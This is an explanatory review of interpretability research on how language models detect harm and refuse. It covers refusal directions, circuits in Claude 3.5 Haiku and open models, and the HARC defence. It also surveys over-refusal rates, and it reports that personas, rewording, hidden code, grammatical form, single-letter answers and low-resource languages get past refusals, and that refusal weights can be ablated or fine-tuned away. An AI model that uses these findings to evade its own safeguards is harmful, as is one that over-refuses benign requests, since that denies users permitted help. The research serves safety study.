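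In seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the resulting vectors controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means or better, with fewer side effects. For example, ablating the difference in means lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the new vector lowered it only to 56.7. Averaged over the models, the drop in score was 40% smaller with the new vectors. The original direction evidently contains some information that isn't needed to control refusal.

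Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of such vectors. They trained several mutually perpendicular directions b₁, b₂, … so that every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with every λ at least zero

would also control refusal. A set of this shape is a cone. With two directions, it is the quarter of a plane between them. The researchers sampled 256 vectors from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model family, although the weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

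Two perpendicular directions can each switch refusal off, as a small example shows. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever the sum of two numbers in the vector exceeds 5. A harmless prompt gives (0, 0) and a harmful one gives (4, 3), a sum of 7. Removing the first number leaves a sum of 3 and removing the second leaves 4, so either removal stops the refusal. Adding 6 to either number makes the model refuse the harmless prompt. Every direction between the two also works, including the difference in means, (4, 3), which leaves (0, 0) when ablated from the harmful prompt's vector.

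This example still has only one test, whether the sum exceeds 5. A cone therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because all the directions in it could be changing the same quantity.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions often weakened the other in later layers, so perpendicular directions are not always independent. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other at any layer they check.

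Several directions came close to this standard and still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together made the model answer more harmful requests, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar gain. This is good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal, but the signals may still combine before the output, as the two numbers in the example do when the later layers add them.

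The researchers trained every vector to reproduce the same target replies, which they had generated with the difference-in-means direction. The search may therefore have favoured signals that produce the same kind of refusal and missed others.

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined how safety training changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They found that one dominant direction predicted refusal, while smaller perpendicular ones tracked features such as role-play and hypothetical framing. They suggest that the single vector a probe finds combines several such directions.

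### Two parts of refusal in Gemma-2-9B

If the refusal direction is a combination of components, we should be able to identify some of them. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to do this in Gemma-2-9B with two kinds of request that the model refuses. Some ask for harmful content, and others ask about the model itself, such as for the text of its system prompt. The model tends to refuse the first kind by mentioning harm and the second with phrases such as "as a large language model".

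Khindkar and Povarova trained two linear classifiers on activations at layer 20 just before the reply. One separates harmful prompts from neutral factual questions, and the other separates self-reference prompts from the same kind of neutral questions. The classifiers' weights give a harmful-content direction and a self-reference direction, which are about 75 degrees apart (cosine similarity 0.25). Following Arditi and colleagues, they also computed the difference in means between the harmful and neutral prompts. Its cosine similarity was 0.68 with the harmful-content direction and 0.24 with the self-reference direction. They describe the single refusal direction as a mixture of components that align with the different categories.

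The angles alone are weak evidence for that description. Each classifier was trained on ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions, where many different directions can separate so few examples perfectly. The harmful-content direction and the difference in means also come from the same prompts, so their similarity of 0.68 may reflect the two fitting methods as much as any structure in the model. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge that the classifiers only suggest candidate directions, and they base their conclusions on interventions.

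For the first intervention, they ablated the 250 SAE features most closely associated with each category:

| Features ablated at layer 20 | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

Ablating random features changed nothing. The two kinds of refusal thus depend at least partly on different features. Despite the drop to 35%, Gemma disclosed little more than before, because most of the lost self-reference refusals became evasions, according to a language model that graded the replies.

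The second intervention concerned the reasons a model gives for refusing. Khindkar and Povarova added the harmful-minus-neutral vector while Gemma answered self-reference requests, which it already declines. Safety-related words and phrases in its replies rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random vectors of the same size. Some of the increase came from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which were on the word list. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the requests, but it now explained that revealing its guidelines could harm people. Adding the self-reference vector to harmful requests changed the wording much less.

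These experiments are also relevant to the yoga reply. When the researchers raised the harmful-content features on 50 ordinary questions, Gemma refused eight, once calling learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". When they raised the self-reference features, it refused seven, and it answered the Spanish question by saying that a language model can't personally learn. Gemma's excuses differed depending on which features were raised, so the harmful-content signal evidently influences the stated reason as well as the refusal, rather than just triggering a standard excuse. It is still unknown whether the signal does this through a judgment of danger or only through a preference for certain words.

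It is also unclear how separate the two pathways remain. At layer 31, ablating the harmful-content features also affected self-reference requests, and many of the strongest features at that layer concern apologies and warnings. Khindkar and Povarova still favour two distinct circuits because the two sets of features matter at different depths. But the self-reference effects behind that comparison are small, and the confidence interval at layer 20 includes zero. The overlap at layer 31 would also be consistent with two separate inputs to a shared process for wording refusals. The main ablation results come from one model and 20 prompts per category, although adding the harm vector also changed the wording in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

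### When one direction is enough

The original result, that a single direction is enough to control refusal, holds even if that direction combines several components with separate sources. Averaging over many harmful prompts blends the components in roughly the proportions in which they usually occur. Adding or removing the blend changes them all together, as with (4, 3) in the example.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. They extracted sets of one, two, three and five directions from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and used each set to induce and suppress refusal. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was nearly as effective as several. Different single directions could each do this. In Qwen, three extraction methods each gave a direction that controlled refusal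 reliably, and in Llama two of the three did.

If a direction derived from harmful prompts is a blend, ablating it should work less well when a model refuses for some other reason. Wang and colleagues tested this by telling the models to refuse every request, including a question about how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Ablating the harmful-prompt directions barely reduced these refusals.

They also extracted directions specifically for instructed refusal, but even five of these failed to control it. Ablating them had little effect in Llama and made many of Qwen's replies incoherent. The extraction method may partly explain this failure, because the researchers read these activations at the end of a completed refusal but read the harm-based directions at the end of the prompt, before any reply. The first result doesn't have this problem because it uses the harm-based directions that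 worked on ordinary safety refusals.

Other refusals that don't involve danger have more in common with safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared safety refusals with refusals where the model can't know the answer. The researchers built 213 sets of four matched questions. A set might include a request for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, a request for the number of a real private individual, and a version of each that the model should answer. For both kinds of refusal, the researchers subtracted the activations on the answerable version from those on the refused one.

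In six models from three families, the two average differences had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report projections of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction, but these add no new evidence because any two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 have a projection of 0.92 onto the line midway between them.

Their probes are more informative. A probe trained on the safety questions classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge questions correctly, while one trained on the knowledge questions classified only 58 to 63% of the safety questions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Much of what the safety-trained probe detects is evidently also present when nothing is dangerous. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the directions for eleven kinds of refusal also partly overlap, with typical cosine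 similarities of 0.4 to 0.6.

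## The circuits that turn detected harm into a withheld answer

Steering and ablation can show that a direction controls refusal, but not which parts of the model compute it or how later layers use it. To find that out, researchers trace circuits, which are sets of connected components or features that together carry out a computation. The components are usually MLPs and attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer). One of these circuits explains how a model gives a wrong answer to a user who has mentioned a harmful plan, which is a less obvious behaviour than refusal.

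### Wrong answers under harm pressure

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied this behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. They wrote 129 questions with two answer options and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do something harmful. Haiku answered all the questions correctly without the statement, but only 48.1% of them correctly with it. They call this effect harm pressure.

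Guessing would give about 50%. A model that always identified the right answer and then chose the other one would score close to zero, so the statement may disrupt the choice rather than reverse it. But a mixture of reversed and unaffected questions would produce the same average.

Goel and colleagues tested three explanations. The first was that the harmful statement changes which answer the model represents as true. Haiku has features that are active on the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Under harm pressure, these features were less active overall, but in about 93% of questions they were still more active on the correct option than on the incorrect one. So the model usually still represented the right answer.

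The second explanation was that attention heads select the correct option as usual and a later component swaps it for the wrong one. If so, the heads would still attend more to the correct option, but they often attended more to the incorrect one. The error therefore arises at or before the selection step.

The third explanation, which the evidence supports, is that refusal features interfere with the attention heads. How much a head copies from an earlier token depends on two vectors, a query computed from the attending token and a key computed from the earlier one. Their dot product is the attention score. If we break both vectors into features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

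score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i on the attending token, bⱼ is the strength of feature j on the earlier token, and Mᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights. When both features are active, a positive Mᵢⱼ raises attention and a negative Mᵢⱼ lowers it.

In an ordinary question, a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer is active on the attending token. This feature has a strongly positive M with the "correct answer" feature, so the heads copy the correct option forward. Under harm pressure, a refusal feature is also active on the attending token, and harm-detection features are active on the tokens it attends to. The M between the refusal and harm-detection features is strongly negative, 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature, and lowers attention to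 the correct option through the harm-detection features active there.

As an invented example, suppose the ordinary pair of features contributes 3 to the correct option's score and 1 to the incorrect option's. The harm signal has strength 1 on the correct option and 0.2 on the incorrect one, and the refusal feature multiplies it by −3. The scores become 3 − 3 = 0 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A head turns scores into shares of attention by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the correct option's share falls from 88% to 40%. The table compares this example with the real experiments.

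| Condition | Share of attention on the correct option (invented example) | Haiku's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 88% | 100% |
| Harmful statement | 40% | 48.1% |
| Refusal feature suppressed | 88% | 93% |
| Harm signal raised on the incorrect option | 88% | 81% |
| Harm signal lowered on the correct option | 88% | No consistent recovery |

Suppressing the single refusal feature restored most of the lost accuracy. Goel and colleagues got the same result when they suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer attention heads, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the recovery, since damage would usually lower accuracy.

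The last row doesn't fit the simple account. If the harm signal on the correct option drives attention away from it, lowering that signal should help as much as raising it on the other option. Goel and colleagues suggest that several features across many layers may carry the harm signal, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. Part of the signal may also lie in what their features fail to reconstruct.

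The refusal feature therefore controls whether the model withholds the answer. It also tracks danger to some extent, since in ordinary text it is active where an assistant detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The evidence for the harm-detection feature is weaker. Raising its activation on the wrong option is enough to change the answer, but the experiments don't show that the feature is necessary.

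The corresponding base model scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so harm pressure appears only after post-training. Goel and colleagues don't know whether post-training created the mechanism or extended an existing one. They found similar interactions when users listed medical symptoms and asked for a diagnosis, or requested a fake invoice. But the detailed evidence comes from one model and one narrow task, and they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

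### From particular harms to a refusal

Eight months earlier, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had traced an ordinary refusal in the same model. They asked Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce chloramine, a toxic gas, when mixed. Haiku refused, although it will advertise either product alone. A detector for harmful words couldn't explain this refusal, because the danger comes from the combination.

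The researchers built a substitute for Haiku's MLPs out of 30 million sparse features. For a single prompt, they computed an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the first word of the reply. They worked backward from the word "I", since Haiku usually begins refusals with "I apologize".

In the graph, features for the two chemicals lead to features for the danger of mixing them. These feed a group of features for harmful requests. That group activates another for refusing, which promotes the word "I". A request for bomb-making instructions follows a similar path. The words "bomb" and "make" lead to features for bomb-making and for dangerous-weapon requests, which feed the general harmful-request group.

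An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on Haiku itself with three interventions on the bleach prompt. When they suppressed the features for the danger of mixing chemicals, Haiku wrote the advertisement and added a warning only later. When they suppressed the harmful-request features, it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement. When they suppressed the features that mark a conversation between a human and an assistant, it skipped the usual apology and immediately warned the user.

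In these results, both refusal and caution depend on the model's specific knowledge that the mixture is dangerous, but only the immediate refusal depends on the harmful-request features. In the graph, features for the assistant role and for refusal also inhibit the features for a warning. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training pushed the model so strongly toward its standard apology that it suppressed an otherwise appropriate warning.

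However, the researchers set features to minus two or minus three times their normal values instead of to zero. These strong interventions show that the features influence the reply, but they may exaggerate how much it normally depends on them.

The same two-step structure appears beyond this prompt. Lindsey and colleagues estimated how features interact across all inputs and found that features for particular harms, such as assassination and blackmail, feed into the general harmful-request features. The specific features are active mostly in ordinary text, and the general ones mostly when a person asks an assistant for something harmful. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. The researchers hypothesize that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general signal that triggers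 refusal. This would explain Zhao and colleagues' finding that harm directions differ more between categories than refusal directions do.

They also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features formed several loose groups by meaning, which fits the evidence that more than one direction can control refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues say their attribution graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends to one token rather than another. The harm-pressure circuit works by changing those patterns, so these graphs would miss its central step.

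### Attention and MLPs in open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Haiku's weights, but they have looked for similar circuits in open models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. It measured how well a probe could detect harm in the vectors that attention and the MLP add at each layer, and how much each vector favoured a refusal.

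For the second measurement, they passed the residual stream directly to the model's output step, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This gives a score z for every possible next token, from which they computed

refusal evidence = ln Σ e^z (refusal tokens) − ln Σ e^z (compliance tokens)

If adding a vector raises this quantity more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, Weng and colleagues count the difference as harm-selective refusal writing.

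Harm was easier to detect in the attention vectors than in the MLP vectors in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, the MLPs did more of the refusal writing than attention did, mostly near the end of the network. Post-training didn't consistently make harm easier to detect, but it increased the MLPs' refusal writing in every pair of base and chat models. The median share of the MLPs' positive refusal writing that came from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%. The measure may favour late layers, because early activations aren't yet in the form that the output step reads. But this applies to the base models too, so it doesn't easily explain the increase.

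Weng and colleagues also tested whether attention in earlier layers influences refusal through the later MLPs. Changing the earlier attention shifted the refusal evidence at the end of the network. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift, while restoring later attention outputs removed substantially less. The signal evidently reaches the output through the MLPs.

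In six models that write out their reasoning before answering, harm stayed detectable throughout the reasoning, but strong refusal writing appeared only just before the answer.

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* reports that MLPs respond selectively to harm, but *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that MLPs push activations toward the refusal direction on both harmful and harmless prompts, and that attention heads supply most of the difference between the two. The papers use different measures, which may explain the disagreement. Attention could move the activations along the refusal direction on harmful prompts, and later MLPs could convert that movement into the words of a refusal.

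*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ by one word to find attention heads that attend more to the harmful word, and distinguishes them from heads that write refusal signals during the reply. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) describes a gate in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B that triggers later "amplifier" heads. Knocking out the gate suppressed most of the contributions from the later heads Frank tested, but the gate isn't a complete refusal mechanism. This kind of circuit also isn't necessarily specific to danger, because Frank studied political censorship as well as harmful requests. Nine more models contain candidate heads, but Frank has not shown that they have the same function.

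In one multilingual model, detected harm had little direct effect on the output. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that harmful and harmless prompts differ most in the middle of the network, at layer 9, whereas the change that accompanies refusal is largest in the late layers. The harm and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities of at most about 0.1. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10 in a single pass, its effect on refusal tokens faded before the output. Zhao and colleagues induced refusals in other models by adding a harmfulness direction, so this result may not hold across models.

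### The weights that produce harmful answers

These circuits help a model withhold an answer. A model that doesn't refuse must still produce the harmful text, and Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for the weights it uses to do so. They collected harmful answers from versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models whose refusals they had disabled. For each weight W, they then computed

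I = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's loss on those answers, which is higher when the answers are less probable. Setting W to zero changes L by approximately −I. If W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.02, then I is −0.01, and deleting the weight raises the loss by about 0.01. The researchers deleted the weights with the most negative scores, but spared any that were also important for ordinary instructions.

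The researchers deleted about 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. To get past refusals, they began the model's reply with a few words of compliance. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, Llama's average score under this attack fell from 0.55 to 0.04. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. When the researchers used the same method to target factual recall, the model also became less able to produce harmful answers, so the method can't isolate every ability it targets.

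Different types of harm partly share the same weights. Deleting the weights identified from malware examples also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues excluded requests that belonged to both the training and test categories, so overlapping examples don't explain these reductions.

Some of the improvement came from extra refusals. After the deletion, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. To check that refusals didn't explain the whole improvement, the researchers also deleted refusal weights and again started the reply for the model. Llama's harmfulness score on new requests still fell, from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46 in the same test. The deleted weights therefore contribute to writing harmful answers, but two of the three models kept much of that ability.

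Much of the underlying knowledge also remained, since fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues say the deleted weights are necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient, because a model with only those weights would not work at all.

Safety training seems to make the weights for harmful answers easier to separate from the rest. In OLMo-3-7B with refusal disabled, pruning those weights reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after the next stage, which trains the model to prefer some responses over others. In both cases, the pruning was allowed to lower accuracy on trivia questions by up to 10 percentage points. This suggests that safety training changes how a model produces harmful text as well as when it refuses, but identifying the cause would require a controlled training experiment.

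Refusal depends on a much narrower part of the network than harmful answers do. Deleting refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as deleting them throughout the model. In Llama these were layers 11 to 15, close to the layer where Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in the earlier Llama-3 8B. For the harmful-answer weights, no block covering a quarter of the network or less was enough to match the effect of deleting them throughout.

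### Producing, recognising and refusing

Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights for refusing harmful requests and, in a separate experiment, the weights for recognising them. They measured recognition by asking the model whether a request was harmful, and sometimes had to write the start of the model's reply to keep it from refusing to answer.

| Model | Weights deleted | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests labelled harmful | Harmless requests labelled harmful |
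|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 85% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful answers | 99% | 100% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 6% | 99% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Harmful answers | 100% | 90% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Refusal | 4% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Recognition | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Without its refusal weights, Llama rarely refused but still labelled nearly every harmful request as harmful. Recognition can therefore survive the loss of refusal, as it did in the fine-tuned models that Zhao and colleagues studied, although here it was impaired. Llama also labelled 39% of harmless requests as harmful, so its d′ fell from about 4.4 to 2.6. Qwen missed more than a third of the harmful requests, and its explanations of why requests were harmful got worse. After a heavier deletion of refusal weights, Qwen objected to a request about pirating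 software on the grounds that "pirate software" was ambiguous.

In the last row, Qwen seems to show the opposite case, refusing harmful requests without recognising them. But it also answered "no" for every harmless request, so the deletion may have removed its tendency to answer "yes" rather than its ability to detect harm. In Llama, Orgad and colleagues couldn't find separate weights for recognising harm. As they deleted more of the candidate weights, the model became worse at recognising harm, but also less factually accurate and less coherent.

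## Requests the model recognises as harmful and answers anyway

Orgad and colleagues got Llama to answer requests that it also labelled harmful, but only after deleting weights from the model. An intact model can also answer such requests when their wording, format or language differs from what its safety training covered.

Some harmful answers come from a failure of recognition rather than this recognition-action gap. The model's activations then don't distinguish the request from a harmless one, so a probe can't flag it and strengthening the link from harm to refusal wouldn't help. In the recognition-action gap, which is a failure of use, the activations do distinguish the request, but the later layers don't turn the difference into a refusal. A probe could still flag such a request.

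It can be hard to tell whether a model recognised a request as harmful and answered anyway, or failed to recognise the harm. A probe may respond to the prompt's vocabulary rather than its harmfulness, or miss a harm signal at another token or layer. The signal can also be absent while the model processes the prompt and appear once it starts to write.

### A map of harm and refusal

The fine-tuning method in *HARC* is based on an analysis of such failures in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers measured each prompt's projections onto the harmfulness and refusal directions, each at its usual token. They used the two projections as coordinates to plot three general kinds of disguised request that the model had failed to refuse. The table gives the results for Llama at layer 27 of 32.

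| Kind of prompt | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Request that assigns the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| Request reworded to sound acceptable | Below zero | High | High |
| Request hidden in computer code | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

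The persona prompts produce a harm signal but no refusal signal, so the model recognises the harm and fails to act on it. With the code prompts, the model seems not to recognise the harm, at least until the reply begins. The reworded requests are harder to explain because they activate the refusal direction and the model still answers them. This doesn't fit the paper's own summary that successful attacks suppress that direction. In Qwen, the persona prompts and the reworded requests have moderate to high values on both axes, so a prompt's position on the plane doesn't reliably predict whether the model will refuse.

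To get the last column, the researchers averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each reply. They produced harmful replies by ablating the refusal direction, then subtracted the average for harmless replies from the average for harmful ones. Along this new direction, replies to the reworded requests were close to replies to plainly harmful requests, even though the reworded prompts had looked harmless.

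The researchers conclude that the model recognises its output as harmful. But the direction contrasts harmful text with harmless text, so a high value may show only that the model is processing text about weapons or fraud, not that it recognises the text as dangerous. This distinction may not matter for a monitor, because a probe that reads the reply could stop it in either case.

### Training both signals to rise

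HARC's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that harmful prompts activate both directions. For each harmful training prompt, the loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities with the two directions and m is 0.5. A persona prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes up its refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive value of either. The same rule applies to the activations averaged over the start of the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

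The formula rewards each signal separately for being high on harmful prompts. Nothing in it makes one signal depend on the other, despite the word "coupling" in the method's full name, and the researchers acknowledge that the coupling comes about indirectly. After training, the two directions are much better aligned in the trained layers and the layers that follow.

The paper compares HARC with the unmodified model and five other methods. These are ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, DPO (training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies), Circuit Breakers and RepBend (which alter how the model represents harmful text), and CAST (which adds a refusal vector when a prompt meets a condition). The harm score runs from 0 to 1 and is averaged over four kinds of disguised request. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest, a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts.

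| Method | Llama harm score | Llama over-refusal | Qwen harm score | Qwen over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

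RepBend reduces harm more than HARC in both models, but only by refusing almost everything. HARC is the only method here that greatly reduces harm in both models without refusing more XSTest prompts, though Circuit Breakers increases these refusals only slightly in Llama.

The over-refusal result doesn't hold in larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC lowered the harm score from 0.618 to 0.064, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.8% to 6.5%. In Qwen-2.5-72B, over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 3.5% on XSTest and from 2.7% to 14.8% on a second test, CoCoNot.

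It is also unclear how much the reply signal contributes. The researchers retrained Llama with parts of the loss removed and scored it on three of the four kinds of disguised request. Refusal training and the term that preserves harmless replies alone cut the harm score from 0.492 to 0.233. Adding the loss on only the prompt lowered the score to 0.120, adding it on only the reply lowered it to 0.113, and using both lowered it to 0.120. In Qwen, the prompt loss alone did slightly better than the two together. The full method had the lowest over-refusal, but in Llama its lead over the prompt-only version was about one test prompt.

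HARC remains weak against requests hidden in code, lowering their harm score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen. The researchers attribute this to the prompts producing almost no harm signal for training to amplify, as one would expect if the model fails to recognise the harm. HARC is also easy to undo. Someone with access to the weights can restore the model's original behaviour by fine-tuning it on about 160 harmful examples, whereas Circuit Breakers remained partly effective up to about 400.

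### The same request in another grammatical form

People also word harmful requests in different ways without meaning to disguise them. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, such as questions in different tenses. They tested 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and counted a request as answered if any of ten attempts gave a harmful reply. Every model answered more requests in the worst form than as commands, with gaps of 15 to 71 percentage points. In three model families, the gap was wider in the larger model.

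Klerings and colleagues then tested whether the models had stopped detecting harm. Their probe works much like Latent Guard, but averages over all the prompt's tokens. Though trained only on commands, it classified about 70% of prompts correctly, whatever their form. They conclude that the models still recognise harm but don't act on it properly.

The accuracy is steady but not high, since the probe gets three prompts in ten wrong and guessing would get five wrong. The test was hard because the harmless prompts covered the same topics as the harmful ones. Even so, the requests a model answers could be largely the ones the probe misses, and an average over all prompts can't rule that out.

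Steering gives better evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers looked for SAE features in early layers that respond to grammatical form and also push activations toward the refusal direction. One feature in layer 5 is active on commands. Gemma had answered 97 harmful requests that were not phrased as commands, and raising this feature made it refuse all of them. Raising random features by the same amount caused refusals in only 18% of cases. Lowering the layer 5 feature on the 100 original commands, all of which Gemma had refused, produced harmful answers to only 8.

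Raising the feature also made Gemma refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless requests it had answered, so doing this wouldn't be a good safeguard. Klerings and colleagues compare refusal to a soft AND-gate that needs both harmful content and the form of a command. Adding the two signals together could produce the same results. Suppose the model refuses when the harm signal plus the command signal exceeds 5. A harmful command scores 4 + 2 = 6 and is refused, but the same request phrased as a question scores 4 + 0 = 4 and is answered. A harmless command on a sensitive topic scores 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 and is answered, but raising its command signal to 4 brings the total to 5.5, so the model refuses. Under either explanation, the harm signal in many of these cases is present but too weak to cause a refusal alone.

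The likely cause is the training data. Commands made up between 59% and 87% of the user prompts that the researchers classified in the post-training data of three open models. To test this explanation, they trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model on a general dataset with safety examples written either only as commands or in mixed forms. After training with commands only, the model answered 85% of requests written in the form it answered most often. Training with mixed forms reduced that share to 8% and preserved general abilities, but the share of commands answered rose from 0 to 23%, so commands became the form the model answered most often.

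### When the answer must be a single letter

Restricting the answer format can also prevent refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Without the answer options, the model refused many of the questions. When it had the options and was told to reply with only a letter, it almost never refused, and it did about as well on the questions it had refused without the options as on the rest.

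Instructing Llama to answer with a single letter affects refusal more than listing answer options does. The researchers took questions that Llama usually refused in open form and measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", as nearly all its refusals do. When they added options but no instruction, the probability was about 0.5. It was between 0.34 and 0.52 when they told the model that the question was multiple-choice, and about 0.05 when they told it to answer with a single letter.

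At layer 11, the activations for open questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the multiple-choice versions, the similarity was below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The probability of the correct letter then jumped between layers 15 and 18. Epifantsev and colleagues propose that selecting a letter this quickly keeps the slower refusal process from building up.

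To test the idea, the researchers removed the ten attention heads that most strongly promote answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.64, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. Refusal did not return in Qwen3-8B.

The heads that promote letters lie mostly in layers 24 to 31, so they can't be what weakens the refusal signal at layer 11. Something earlier in the network must respond to the instruction, and the study doesn't identify it. The experiment shows that letters and refusals compete near the output, but even there only about a third of the probability lost by the correct letter went to the refusal word.

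The study does not measure the harm signal, so the model may have failed to recognise the requests as harmful, or it may have recognised them and answered anyway. Answering may not be a failure, since picking a multiple-choice letter helps a user less than a written explanation would. The finding matters most for testing, because a multiple-choice score shows what a model knows about a hazardous subject but not whether it would refuse to explain it.

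### Requests in other languages

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found signs of both failures in one experiment. They translated 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one of similar structure and length, from English into 17 other languages, and sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists for them. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of the harmful requests in the tier with the most text and more than 70% in the two with the least.

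In the third tier, probes still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.85, even where the models often answered the harmful ones. This suggests that the models recognised the harm but didn't use that information to refuse. In the bottom tier, the AUROC for two languages fell close to 0.5, or chance, in the late layers, which suggests that the models failed to recognise harmful requests in those languages. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

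Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each language, so the probes could all achieve a high AUROC even though the harm signal differs between languages. The harm directions were 40 to 65 degrees away from the English ones in the top tier and 85 to 90 degrees away in the bottom tier. If the refusal circuit responds only to the English direction, a harm signal 10 units long contributes 10 × cos 50° = 6.4 units at an angle of 50 degrees, but only 0.9 at 85 degrees. The signal could therefore be as strong as in English and still fall short of the threshold for refusal.

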